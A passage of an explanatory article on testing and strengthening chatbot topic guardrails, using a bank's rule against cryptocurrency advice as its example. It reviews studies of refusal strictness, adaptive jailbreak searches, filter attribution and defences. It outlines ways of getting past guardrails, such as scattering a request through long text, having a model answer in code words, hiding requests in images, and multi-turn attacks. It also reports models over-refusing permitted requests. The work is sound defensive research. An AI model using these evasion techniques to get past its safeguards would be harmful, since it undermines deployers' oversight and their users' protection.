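B's refusals are more robust, but A still withholds 45 answers after the search and B only 15. The conditional rates may also be measured on questions of different difficulty. If B refuses only the most blatant questions while A also refuses many borderline ones, the questions B refuses could be harder to disguise. A deployer should therefore report strictness next to the conditional rate.

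Both rates count requests, not messages. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this makes the name "attack success rate" misleading. A request usually counts as a success if any attempt at it works, so more attempts can raise the rate but never lower it.

### Ten models and the name of a country

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu et al., September 2026) measured both properties in ten models. Four came from US developers (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese developers (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are small open models.

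To measure strictness, the researchers wrote 72 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen who wanted to do something lawful and peaceful. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the government differed. The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models openly refused.

| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place |
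|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| US-developed | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Small open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, for example, wrote a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

General caution can't explain this gap, because the task was the same in every version. The results for the invented places also show that the models weren't just reacting to place names. But the US-developed models refused more often for China too, so the gap isn't unique to Chinese-developed models, and the experiment can't establish whether Chinese regulation caused it.

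A simpler comparison between the two groups of developers gave much weaker evidence than changing one detail within the same request. The gap between the groups' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But when the researchers reassigned the eight models to two groups of four in every possible way, 24% of the groupings produced a difference at least that large.

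Refusal rates also depended on the type of activity. Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising other people and 32.6% of requests for help with writing or research that the citizen would do alone. When the planned event supported the government, they still refused 53.7% of the organising requests.

The researchers then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese-developed models. Deflections made up 23% of the answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. Some deflections were heavily qualified answers that gave part of the help. Still, an audit that counted only open refusals would miss much of the withholding in Chinese. By that count, the gap between China and a foreign country was 62 points in English but 18 in Chinese. The gap in Chinese rose to 32 points when the researchers also counted the partial answers as failures to help.

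### Refusals that a search recovered

To measure robustness, Liu and colleagues used a separate set of 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, such as manipulating elections or censoring the press. The results therefore don't show how easily a user could get a chatbot to fulfill the petition requests it had refused.

Whenever a model refused, an automated search combined rewrites from a fixed library, including changes to framing, persona, language and layout. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 against the original request, and the search favoured the kinds of rewrite that had raised the score. Only a 10 counted as a success, and the search stopped after at most 64 attempts.

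In English, it recovered 74.5% of the requests that the Chinese-developed models had first refused. The table gives the conditional attack success rate, in percent, for each model and language.

| Model | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4 | 73.9 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3 | 17.6 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6 | 34.6 | 38.0 |
| *All US-developed* | *40.7* | *48.0* | *52.1* |
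| Doubao | 69.4 | 86.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek | 87.5 | 26.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6 | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
| *All Chinese-developed* | *74.5* | *60.2* | *65.9* |

The averages hide large differences between models and between languages. In English, GPT-4o's refusals were easier to overcome than those of three of the four Chinese-developed models, while Claude's were almost never overcome. DeepSeek was the least robust model in English but the second most robust in French, and Claude's refusals were overcome almost four times as often in Chinese as in English. A deployer who tests only in English therefore can't claim robustness for customers who write in other languages.

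Strictness and robustness were essentially unrelated across the models. Several Chinese-developed models were among the strictest, but the adaptive search got past them. Only Claude and Gemini were both fairly strict and hard to get past.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It measures strictness as the share of requests a model didn't fully satisfy, so a half-helpful answer counts as strict. Gemini looks much more lenient if only open refusals count, since it refused only 20.7% of 58 harmful political requests in another part of the study. Ten models are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

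Liu and colleagues call the attack results preliminary and describe them as a standardised stress test, not an estimate of what real users would obtain. They added no system prompt, so the figures measure only refusals built into the models or the developers' services. A topic rule that a bank writes into a system prompt could be more robust than those refusals, or less.

### What a failed search shows

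Even if all 64 attempts at a request fail, the refusal may not be robust. A different library of rewrites, a more capable attacking model or a 65th attempt might have worked. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their conditional rates as lower limits on what a determined user could recover.

Statistics can add something, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose each attempt is independent of the others and has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁴. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

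(1 − *p*)⁶⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046

After 64 failures, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as 4.6%, or about one success in every 22 messages. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53).

The upper limit after *n* failures is about 3/*n*, so a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1%.

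The limit applies only to further attempts drawn in the same way. If the bank's tester picks framings at random from a list of 20, a run of failures is evidence only about the framings on that list, and a customer may think of a 21st. An adaptive user's chance of success also changes as they learn from earlier answers, so the 4.6% figure doesn't apply to Liu and colleagues' search, which was adaptive.

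Testers can also overstate their evidence by counting messages instead of requests. Suppose a tester makes 64 attempts at each of 50 bitcoin questions and never succeeds. Treating all 3,200 messages as independent gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate of about 3/3,200, or less than 0.1%. But if the rule is hard to get past on a given question, most of the 64 attempts at that question will fail together, so they aren't 64 independent pieces of evidence. If the 50 questions were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar questions on which the search would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

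### Refusals that hide a likely answer

A test can miss failures even when the prompt stays the same, because a model can give many different answers and a tester may see only one. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, which makes a model choose the most likely next token at each step. Deployed chatbots often choose tokens more randomly, so a customer may get an answer that this kind of test would not reveal.

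In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harmful output a test can miss if it checks only one response per request. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, none of the answers was harmful, so all four had an attack success rate of 0%. They then followed the more probable alternatives at each step, had a judge label the resulting texts, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

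By this measure, the probability of a harmful answer was 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models but 21% for Mistral 7B. A customer who asked Mistral the same question several times would have a good chance of getting a harmful answer, although all three models had perfect scores on the simple test.

The order changed when the researchers tried 18 known jailbreak templates and used the most effective one. The probability rose to about 91% for the Qwen models and 78% for Mistral. The Qwen models were much safer than Mistral with plain requests but somewhat less safe with the best template, which is another case of stricter models being less robust.

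This method needs the model's probabilities, which many deployers can't get, and it leaves out unlikely continuations. Any deployer could repeat each request and report how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of repetitions, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends.

### Small rates and many conversations

Suppose the bank's assistant breaks its topic rule in 0.1% of conversations in which a customer asks about cryptocurrency. Over 100,000 such conversations, the bank should expect about 100 bypasses. Yet a test of 500 conversations would have a 61% chance of finding none (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

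In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict rare failures from a small test. They estimate the probability that each test message would get the unwanted answer, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability may be small but is rarely zero. They then look at the highest of these probabilities and how quickly it rises as the number of messages grows.

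Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one message in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose the best message in 100 gets a bitcoin explanation 0.1% of the time, and the best in 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. Using logarithms to base 10, −log *Q* falls from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. The next two steps take it to 1.33 and 0.89:

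| Number of messages | −log *Q* | Success rate of the best message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

The bank could learn from 1,000 messages that a much larger set will probably include one that works fairly often, even if none of the 1,000 produced an explanation when first sent.

Jones and colleagues used 900 messages about dangerous substances to predict the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are rough, but far better than assuming that a clean test proves there is no risk. The method assumes that later messages come from the same source as the test messages and that nobody adapts to the refusals, so it could help the bank forecast accidental failures with ordinary customers, but not the success of a deliberate search.

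Whether 100 bypasses matter depends on the standard of robustness. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence isn't robust if any kind of adaptive attack defeats it, and that testers shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power. Liu and colleagues use a looser standard, drawn from the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who described censorship as friction. Making information harder to get can deter most people even if determined ones still find it.

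The strict standard suits dangerous information, where a single success may do great harm. For the bank, friction is probably enough, since its main worry is ordinary customers who take the assistant's words as investment advice. But the bank should then claim only that a bypass takes a certain amount of effort, not that it is impossible.

### Which part of the system refused

If the bank adds a separate filter, the filter can block a message or the model can decline it. An overall refusal rate combines the two, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) separates the two.

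The separation is easy for anyone who runs the system. A blocked message never reaches the model, and the filter returns a fixed text in place of an answer. Testers can count the exact copies of that text as the filter's blocks, *B*, and have a judge count the model's own refusals, *M*. The filter's share of the refusals is

*B* / (*B* + *M*)

Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept text and images. They used 100 harmful requests in each test and changed only what the filter received.

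| What the filter received | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The result was 0% because the filter never received the requests, not because it judged them badly. In a related test, it also blocked none of the harmless requests that the researchers sent as images. A filter that could read images blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests.

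The overall refusal rate can hide how many refusals came from the filter. With one model, 91 of 100 answers were refusals when it ran behind a text-only filter, and all 100 were refusals when it ran behind an image-reading filter. The text-only filter produced none of the 91 refusals, while the image-reading filter produced 99 of the 100.

The 99% result came from an unrealistic test. The researchers gave the filter the plain request while the model received the disguised one, but in real use the filter would receive only what the attacker sent. They examined published test software and found that its design makes this mistake easy, although they didn't find a published result that the mistake had inflated.

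The share of messages the filter blocks also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. In the realistic test, the filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 messages, but the attack success rate was only 9 to 20 percentage points lower than without a filter. Some of the blocked messages would have failed anyway.

The bank can measure its filter's effect by running the same test with the filter switched off. Suppose that with the filter on, the filter blocks 30 of 100 forbidden questions and the model declines another 45. The filter then accounts for 30 of the 75 refusals, or 40%. But if the model declines 65 of the 100 with the filter off, the filter has added only ten refusals. The bank would need to know this before it replaced the model with a cheaper one, because most of the refusals might disappear with the old model.

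### What a credible claim includes

"Our assistant blocks 99% of attacks" could describe any of these situations. A claim that others can check and compare has to describe the test as well as the result. The bank's might look like this:

| Part of the claim | What the bank might report |
|---|---|
| Rule | No discussion of cryptocurrency, tested with 200 forbidden questions that staff chose in advance |
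| Judge | An automated content check, with people reading every apparent success and a sample of the failures |
| Access | Testers had the system prompt and the assistant's answers, but not the filter's scores |
| Budget | Up to 500 messages per question, from accounts that the bank didn't block |
| Kinds of attacker | Plain repetition, an evolutionary search and ten people |
| Over-refusal | 3% of 1,000 permitted questions, 200 of which mentioned cryptocurrency |

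For example, the assistant might refuse 190 of the 200 questions when asked plainly, and testers might later get answers to 38 of those 190. Its strictness would be 95%, and the conditional attack success rate would be 20%.

**The rule** determines whether an answer counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful test requests from an earlier study and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A chatbot that answered the borderline and allowed requests might have been following its rule correctly.

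**The judge** can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to a judge that looked for useful content.

**Access** includes what the testers could see and what the filter could read. If the guardrail holds against testers who have more access than real users, the test can still support a claim of robustness. But giving the filter information it would never get in real use makes the system look better than it is.

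A deployer can fairly compare two results only if both attacks had the same budget. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 answers per request in which to succeed and the second had one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Changing the budget can even reverse which attack does better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewrote requests beat a science-fiction template by 64% to 32% on the model Vicuna. The rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and the template only one. When each could collect up to five, the template won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

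Every test should include plain repetition because it is the simplest attack and can be surprisingly strong. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 7B unchanged 50 times, at a very high temperature, and got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

A claim of robustness covers only the **kinds of attacker** used in testing. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people succeeded where the automated search had failed. If the bank has tested only with an automated search, it can't claim that its assistant resists people.

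**The over-refusal rate** measures how often a robust assistant also refuses permitted requests. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the setup with the best safety result on Gemini models also refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests. The bank's assistant could reach a conditional attack success rate of zero by refusing every message. The bank's permitted test questions should include some that resemble forbidden ones, such as why a payment to a cryptocurrency exchange failed, because an overcautious assistant is most likely to refuse those.

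## Defences and the conditions they remove

The bank has to judge a defence by what honest customers lose as well as by what it stops, since refusing every message would stop every attack. A search succeeds when the guardrail has gaps, the replies show which attempts came close, sending messages takes little time or money, and the answer is worth the effort. A defence can weaken any of these conditions, but most research has focused on closing gaps.

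### Filters that describe the assistant's purpose

A topic filter can block a forbidden topic, such as cryptocurrency, or allow only topics that fit the assistant's purpose, such as banking. Uber's filter mainly takes the second approach. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how it compares each message with a written list of the kinds of request an assistant should accept, then checks the assistant's answer against a similar list. The filter is a language model that only has to produce one word, "allow" or "block".

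To draft the list, the researchers have another model read the assistant's code, tools and system prompt to work out what the assistant is for. They then run the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, and add the legitimate requests the list missed.

The comparison covered several versions of the filter on messages for four assistants, including one for bank customers. The hardest out-of-purpose messages were requests that a different assistant should accept, such as a hotel booking sent to the bank's assistant. All figures in the table are percentages.

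| What the filter was given | Out-of-purpose messages blocked | Attacks blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3 | 92.6 | 3.7 |
| A list of permitted requests | 83.3 | 96.8 | 3.7 |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5 | 97.0 | 3.6 |
| A list of forbidden requests | 14.5 | 87.2 | 8.7 |
| The revised list and the forbidden list | 96.8 | 99.2 | 8.2 |

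Most versions of the filter caught open attacks, so they differed mainly on harmless requests unrelated to the assistant's job. The forbidden list did badly on requests like booking a hotel because it mostly described attacks. This result isn't evidence against a cryptocurrency filter, which would name the subject it was supposed to catch. Using both lists blocked the most unwanted messages but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked.

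The researchers revised the permitted list after studying the filter's mistakes on the same benchmark, which could inflate the result. But they also checked the improvement on held-out messages.

The filter can only allow or block a whole message, and it blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. A bank customer who asked why a payment had failed and whether bitcoin was a good investment would probably get no answer to either question. Counting these mixed messages as legitimate would raise the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 17.1%.

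Customers have to wait for the filter twice, so it must be fast, which limits how good it can be. In one comparison, the model Uber chose took 95 milliseconds and let through 15% of adversarial messages, while another took 150 milliseconds and let through 7%. The smallest model was the fastest, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests.

Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%. Those rates describe ordinary traffic and don't measure how well the filter stops a user who keeps trying. The filter also judges each message without the earlier conversation, and the researchers did not test attacks spread over several messages.

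The 2024 off-topic detector from Singapore shows that a filter can be nearly perfect in testing and do much worse elsewhere. Chua and colleagues wanted a filter that would be ready before a chatbot had real users, so they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages. A small model trained on some of these pairs caught 99% of off-topic messages in a test set from the same source, but only 68% of the prompts in a public collection of jailbreaks. A second design did worse on the first test, at 95%, but better on the jailbreaks, at 82%.

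### Reminding the model of its rule

A deployer can also strengthen the rule inside the conversation. Lei and colleagues suspected that a long, disguised question weakens a model's attention to its system prompt just before it answers. So they added a sentence after each user message telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The table shows the effect in English as percentages.

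| Model | Permitted questions accepted, before and after | Disguised off-topic questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 → 98.29 | 4.21 → 85.43 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 → 98.19 | 63.35 → 73.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 → 56.57 | 37.32 → 93.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.71 → 37.14 | 18.21 → 69.30 |

The one-sentence reminder raised Llama's overall score by 41 points to 95. But it also made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject more than two-fifths of the permitted questions, and its score fell from 80 to 71. The effect also depended on the language. With the reminder, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model accepted slightly more permitted questions in English, but its acceptance rate in Hindi fell from 67% to 19%.

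The instruction to restate the request in its simplest form helped Llama less than the other instruction did, but it led Gemini to refuse fewer permitted questions. With it, Gemini accepted 82% of permitted questions and refused 71% of disguised ones. So a bank can't rely on someone else's results to choose between the two instructions, and has to test both on its own model in every language its customers use.

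Both instructions take almost no effort to add, so they are worth trying first. However, the researchers wrote the disguised questions before they added the instructions, and nobody then searched for wordings that worked despite them. The 85% for Llama therefore comes from a static test.

### Steering a model towards refusal

Steering can also push a model towards refusing a subject. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) computed a direction for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model from political questions the model refused and questions it answered.

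Steering was tested on questions about politics around the world and on 100 general prompts. Without it, the model refused 25% of the political questions. Steering could raise this to nearly 50% with little effect on the general prompts, or to 72% with a modest increase in general refusals. When the target was 100%, the model also refused most of the general prompts and became largely unusable.

The direction was computed mainly from questions about Chinese politics, which may be part of the difficulty, and questions about the target subject might work better. The direction could also partly represent refusal in general, and if so, applying it more strongly would affect every subject.

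The opposite experiment suggests that this depends on the model. When the researchers subtracted the direction, the large model's refusals on Chinese politics fell from 92% to 24%, but it still refused 99% of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter model, similar steering cut refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues think small models represent different kinds of refusal in much the same way, which would make it hard to adjust one without the others.

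Lei and colleagues tested steering on a banking assistant built on a small Qwen model. Steering raised refusals of disguised questions from 24% to 45% and lowered acceptance of permitted questions from 97% to 91%. This is a useful gain, but the assistant still answered more than half of the disguised questions.

García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest steering the model only when a prompt looks political. This would leave general prompts unaffected, but the deployer would need a reliable way to recognise political prompts, which is the same problem a topic filter has. A bank that rents its model usually can't use steering.

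### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that guard its models against questions about weapons, have the longest public record of attack and repair. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model wrote examples of each kind, and other programs translated, paraphrased and disguised them. The researchers then trained one filter to check the user's message and another to check the answer while the model was writing it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

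A bank could write a similar list that permits explanations of blocked payments and of the word "blockchain", but restricts advice on buying, storing or choosing a cryptocurrency. The permitted topics matter as much as the restricted ones because they give the filter examples of innocent messages that mention cryptocurrency.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its test questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot.

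An improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of failed attacks were on the earlier version, so it would be a mistake to quote that figure alongside the improved version's small rise in refusals. Attackers later found one fully successful method.

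*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request through a longer text, so that the filter on the message detected nothing forbidden. They could also have the model answer in code words. For example, a bank customer might have the assistant call bitcoin "tomatoes", and a filter that checked only the answer would classify it as shopping advice.

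The remedy was a single filter that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In tests with paid attackers, the older pair of filters had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, while the new filter had two in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but with so few failures, a difference at least this large in the new filter's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if both systems were equally weak. The time attackers needed to get every question answered also suggests an improvement. They found four methods that did this against the older system, after 27 hours on average, and one against the new system, after 100 hours.

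The new filter cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller filter in front of it. The small filter checks every conversation and sends the roughly 10% that look suspicious to the larger one. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each leads only to a second check, not a refusal. Together with other savings, this cut the system's running cost by more than a factor of five. Paid attackers found no method that got the model to answer every question as fully as an unprotected model would, but experts outside the paid programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

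The final version also uses the main model's activations, which adds almost no computation because the model computes them anyway. It refused 0.05% of ordinary exchanges. After 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

This record is good evidence that developers can reduce over-refusal without giving up robustness. Changing a filter's threshold reduces either over-refusals or missed attacks but increases the other, while a filter that checks more of the conversation can reduce both.

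The 0.05% figure would probably not carry over to a bank. Few people ask a general chatbot about anything close to weapons, whereas many bank customers have innocent questions about payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Sharma and colleagues found that over-refusal was already more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The bank would need to measure over-refusal on questions near its own boundary.

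### Replies that mislead the search

A filter that returns the same refusal every time doesn't reveal how close an attempt came, so a search can't rank its failed attempts. It also makes failures very easy to recognise, so an automated judge that might misclassify a vague or partial answer will rarely score a fixed refusal as a success.

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proposes making it hard for the attacker to recognise success. When a filter detects an attack, it returns a harmless decoy that looks like the forbidden answer. The attacker's judge then reports false successes.

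Suppose a filter misses 2% of forbidden answers and the attacker's judge recognises 90% of the real ones. Each attempt then has a 1.8% chance of producing a success that the attacker notices. If the filter simply blocks the rest, the chance of at least one such success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84

Now suppose the filter sends decoys and the judge accepts 60% of them. An attempt has a 0.98 × 0.60 = 58.8% chance of producing a false success, so the share of apparent successes that are real is

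0.018/(0.018 + 0.588) ≈ 0.03

An attacker who checks *K* apparent successes by hand finds a real one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.03)ᴷ

This is 3% for one check, 26% for ten and 95% for 100, so decoys don't stop a patient attacker. They move the work of checking answers from the program back to a person, which helps only if checking takes time or expertise.

The experiments fit this account. The researchers ran three attack programs against two models, with 50 harmful requests for each combination. Of the 300 runs, 41 really succeeded when the filter blocked what it detected, compared with one when it sent decoys instead. One of the programs, GPTFuzz, had previously averaged 34 to 38 attempts per run, but with decoys it stopped after about six or seven because it recorded a decoy as a success.

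The 2025 defence in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* is similar, but it starts only after the main model refuses. A second model then writes a decoy, and a third judges whether the decoy would fool an attacker and sends it back for improvement if not. The researchers tested 96 combinations of model, attack and test set, and the attack success rate fell below 5% in half of them. The defence was much weaker against an attack carried out over a whole conversation. On one test set, that attack still succeeded 74% to 80% of the time against three of the six models.

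According to the paper, the defence doesn't affect a model's usefulness because it acts only after a refusal. The test behind this claim measured how well models follow harmless instructions about, for example, length and format, which they would seldom refuse. It therefore couldn't detect the main harm to honest users, which comes from over-refusal. If the bank's assistant wrongly refused to explain a blocked payment, the customer would at least know to phone the bank. With decoys, the customer would instead get a plausible but empty answer and might act on it.

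Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study this effect on honest users. They suggest that decoys may suit systems in which programs interact with other programs, but acknowledge that people using a chatbot may need a clear refusal. The bank's chatbot serves people, so clear refusals suit it better than decoys.

### Making messages expensive

A deployer can slow a search by limiting how many messages each user may send. How much this helps depends on how often attempts get past the guardrail. The paid attackers who tested Anthropic's older filters needed about 53,000 queries for each serious failure. At 50 messages a day, one person would take almost three years to send that many. But if each attempt at the bank's bitcoin question has a 2% chance of working, a customer with the same limit could succeed once a day on average.

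The deployer can also watch for repeated violations, because a filter that judges one message at a time can't detect a search. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which presents their one-bit search.

The bank might slow down any customer whose messages trigger the filter three times in a month. Suppose an honest customer sends 20 messages a month and each has a 1% chance of triggering the filter by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of three or more is about 0.1%, so the rule would affect about 100 of 100,000 honest customers each month. Someone whose attempts trigger the filter 90% of the time would reach the limit after three or four messages.

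In practice, the mistakes would not be independent. A customer whose payment to an exchange has failed may ask about it several times in slightly different words, and an overcautious filter could block every version. This customer looks much like someone searching for a bypass. The bank should therefore respond to repeated triggers with something mild, such as a delay or an offer to speak to staff, rather than a ban, which would punish customers the filter had wrongly blocked.

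Monitoring works only if the bank can tell which messages come from the same person. It can do this for customers who have logged in, but visitors to a public web page can start again with a new session. Requiring a login would make a search harder, but it would also turn away people who want to ask about an account before opening one.

### Leaving less to gain

A deployer can tolerate more bypasses if each one yields little. This matters most for assistants that can act, for example by sending emails or moving money. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oracle system in which an application's owner writes a charter for each AI agent, setting out its role, the messages it may exchange and the tools it may use. Ordinary code enforces some of these limits. In one example, an agent that reads a database can't contact the email service directly. An attacker can't change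 that by rewording a message, because the check doesn't depend on how a model interprets it.

On six benchmarks, with three models as agents, the system cut attack success rates by 71.5% to 86.3% compared with unprotected agents, with no clear loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The hard limits account for only part of this reduction, because the system also uses language models to look for suspicious instructions. Even with an 86.3% reduction, about one in seven of the attacks that worked on unprotected agents would still work.

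The system can also pause and ask the user to approve a sensitive action. This works well against a stranger who hides an instruction in a payment reference, because the customer would see an unexpected transfer and reject it. It doesn't help when the customer is the one trying to get past the rule, because they will approve the action.

The bank can apply the same principle to a topic rule by deciding what the assistant needs for its job. An assistant that explains blocked payments has to read the customer's payment records, but it doesn't need to make transfers or see anyone else's account. The bank can also limit the length of answers. This would hardly affect a customer with a question about card fees, but it would make the assistant a poor source of free computer code, which is what drew people to Chipotle's chatbot.

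These limits don't stop the assistant from talking about bitcoin. If the bank is worried that customers will take the assistant's words as investment advice, withholding tools doesn't help, because the words themselves cause the harm.

### Why filters leave gaps

There are strong reasons to think no filter on a capable chatbot can block every workaround. One, from Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, is that a user can combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one. Checking the whole conversation helps if it contains all the pieces, but the user can ask for them in separate chats.

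A user can also hide the meaning of a request. To catch every disguise, a filter would have to understand everything the main model understands, including languages, ciphers and private codes. Such a filter would probably cost about as much to run as the main model, and deployers want filters to be cheap and fast. Both problems arise in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that even filters a leading developer had trained for the purpose were vulnerable to scattered requests and coded answers.

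Soosahabi and Namsani show that if every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, however small, a filter that only blocks what it detects will eventually fail against someone who can keep trying.

The conclusion depends on the chance of success never falling to zero. It falls to zero if the deployer bans the account, or if the assistant can only choose from answers that the bank's staff have written. The result also doesn't establish how many attempts an attacker needs, so a filter that must eventually fail may still take more attempts than anyone is willing to make. If the chance is one in a million per attempt, an attacker needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance of success.

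Some of the argument also matters less for a topic rule than for dangerous information. A customer who pieces together an answer from permitted ones hasn't broken the bank's rule, whereas instructions for a weapon are dangerous once assembled, even if each piece was harmless.

Disguises that defeat strong filters can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, it answered 74% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32% and 49% with two methods that scattered the request and disguised the answer. A wrong answer still breaks the bank's rule, but few customers would put in that much effort for an unreliable answer.

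Making a topic rule harder to bypass is often enough. A bank that doesn't want its chatbot to give advice about bitcoin, for example, mainly needs to stop customers who ask openly or reword the question once or twice, because they are the ones likely to rely on the reply. Someone who spends an evening getting past the filter knows that the bank doesn't want to give this advice.

Making an attack take more effort is a less reliable defence when a single answer can do the damage. One user's question about Narendra Modi drew a reply from Gemini that caused a dispute with an Indian minister, and a journalist or political opponent might be willing to send hundreds of messages to get an answer like that. A deployer facing this risk has more reason to accept over-refusal, or to replace the model's answers on the subject with text its staff have written.
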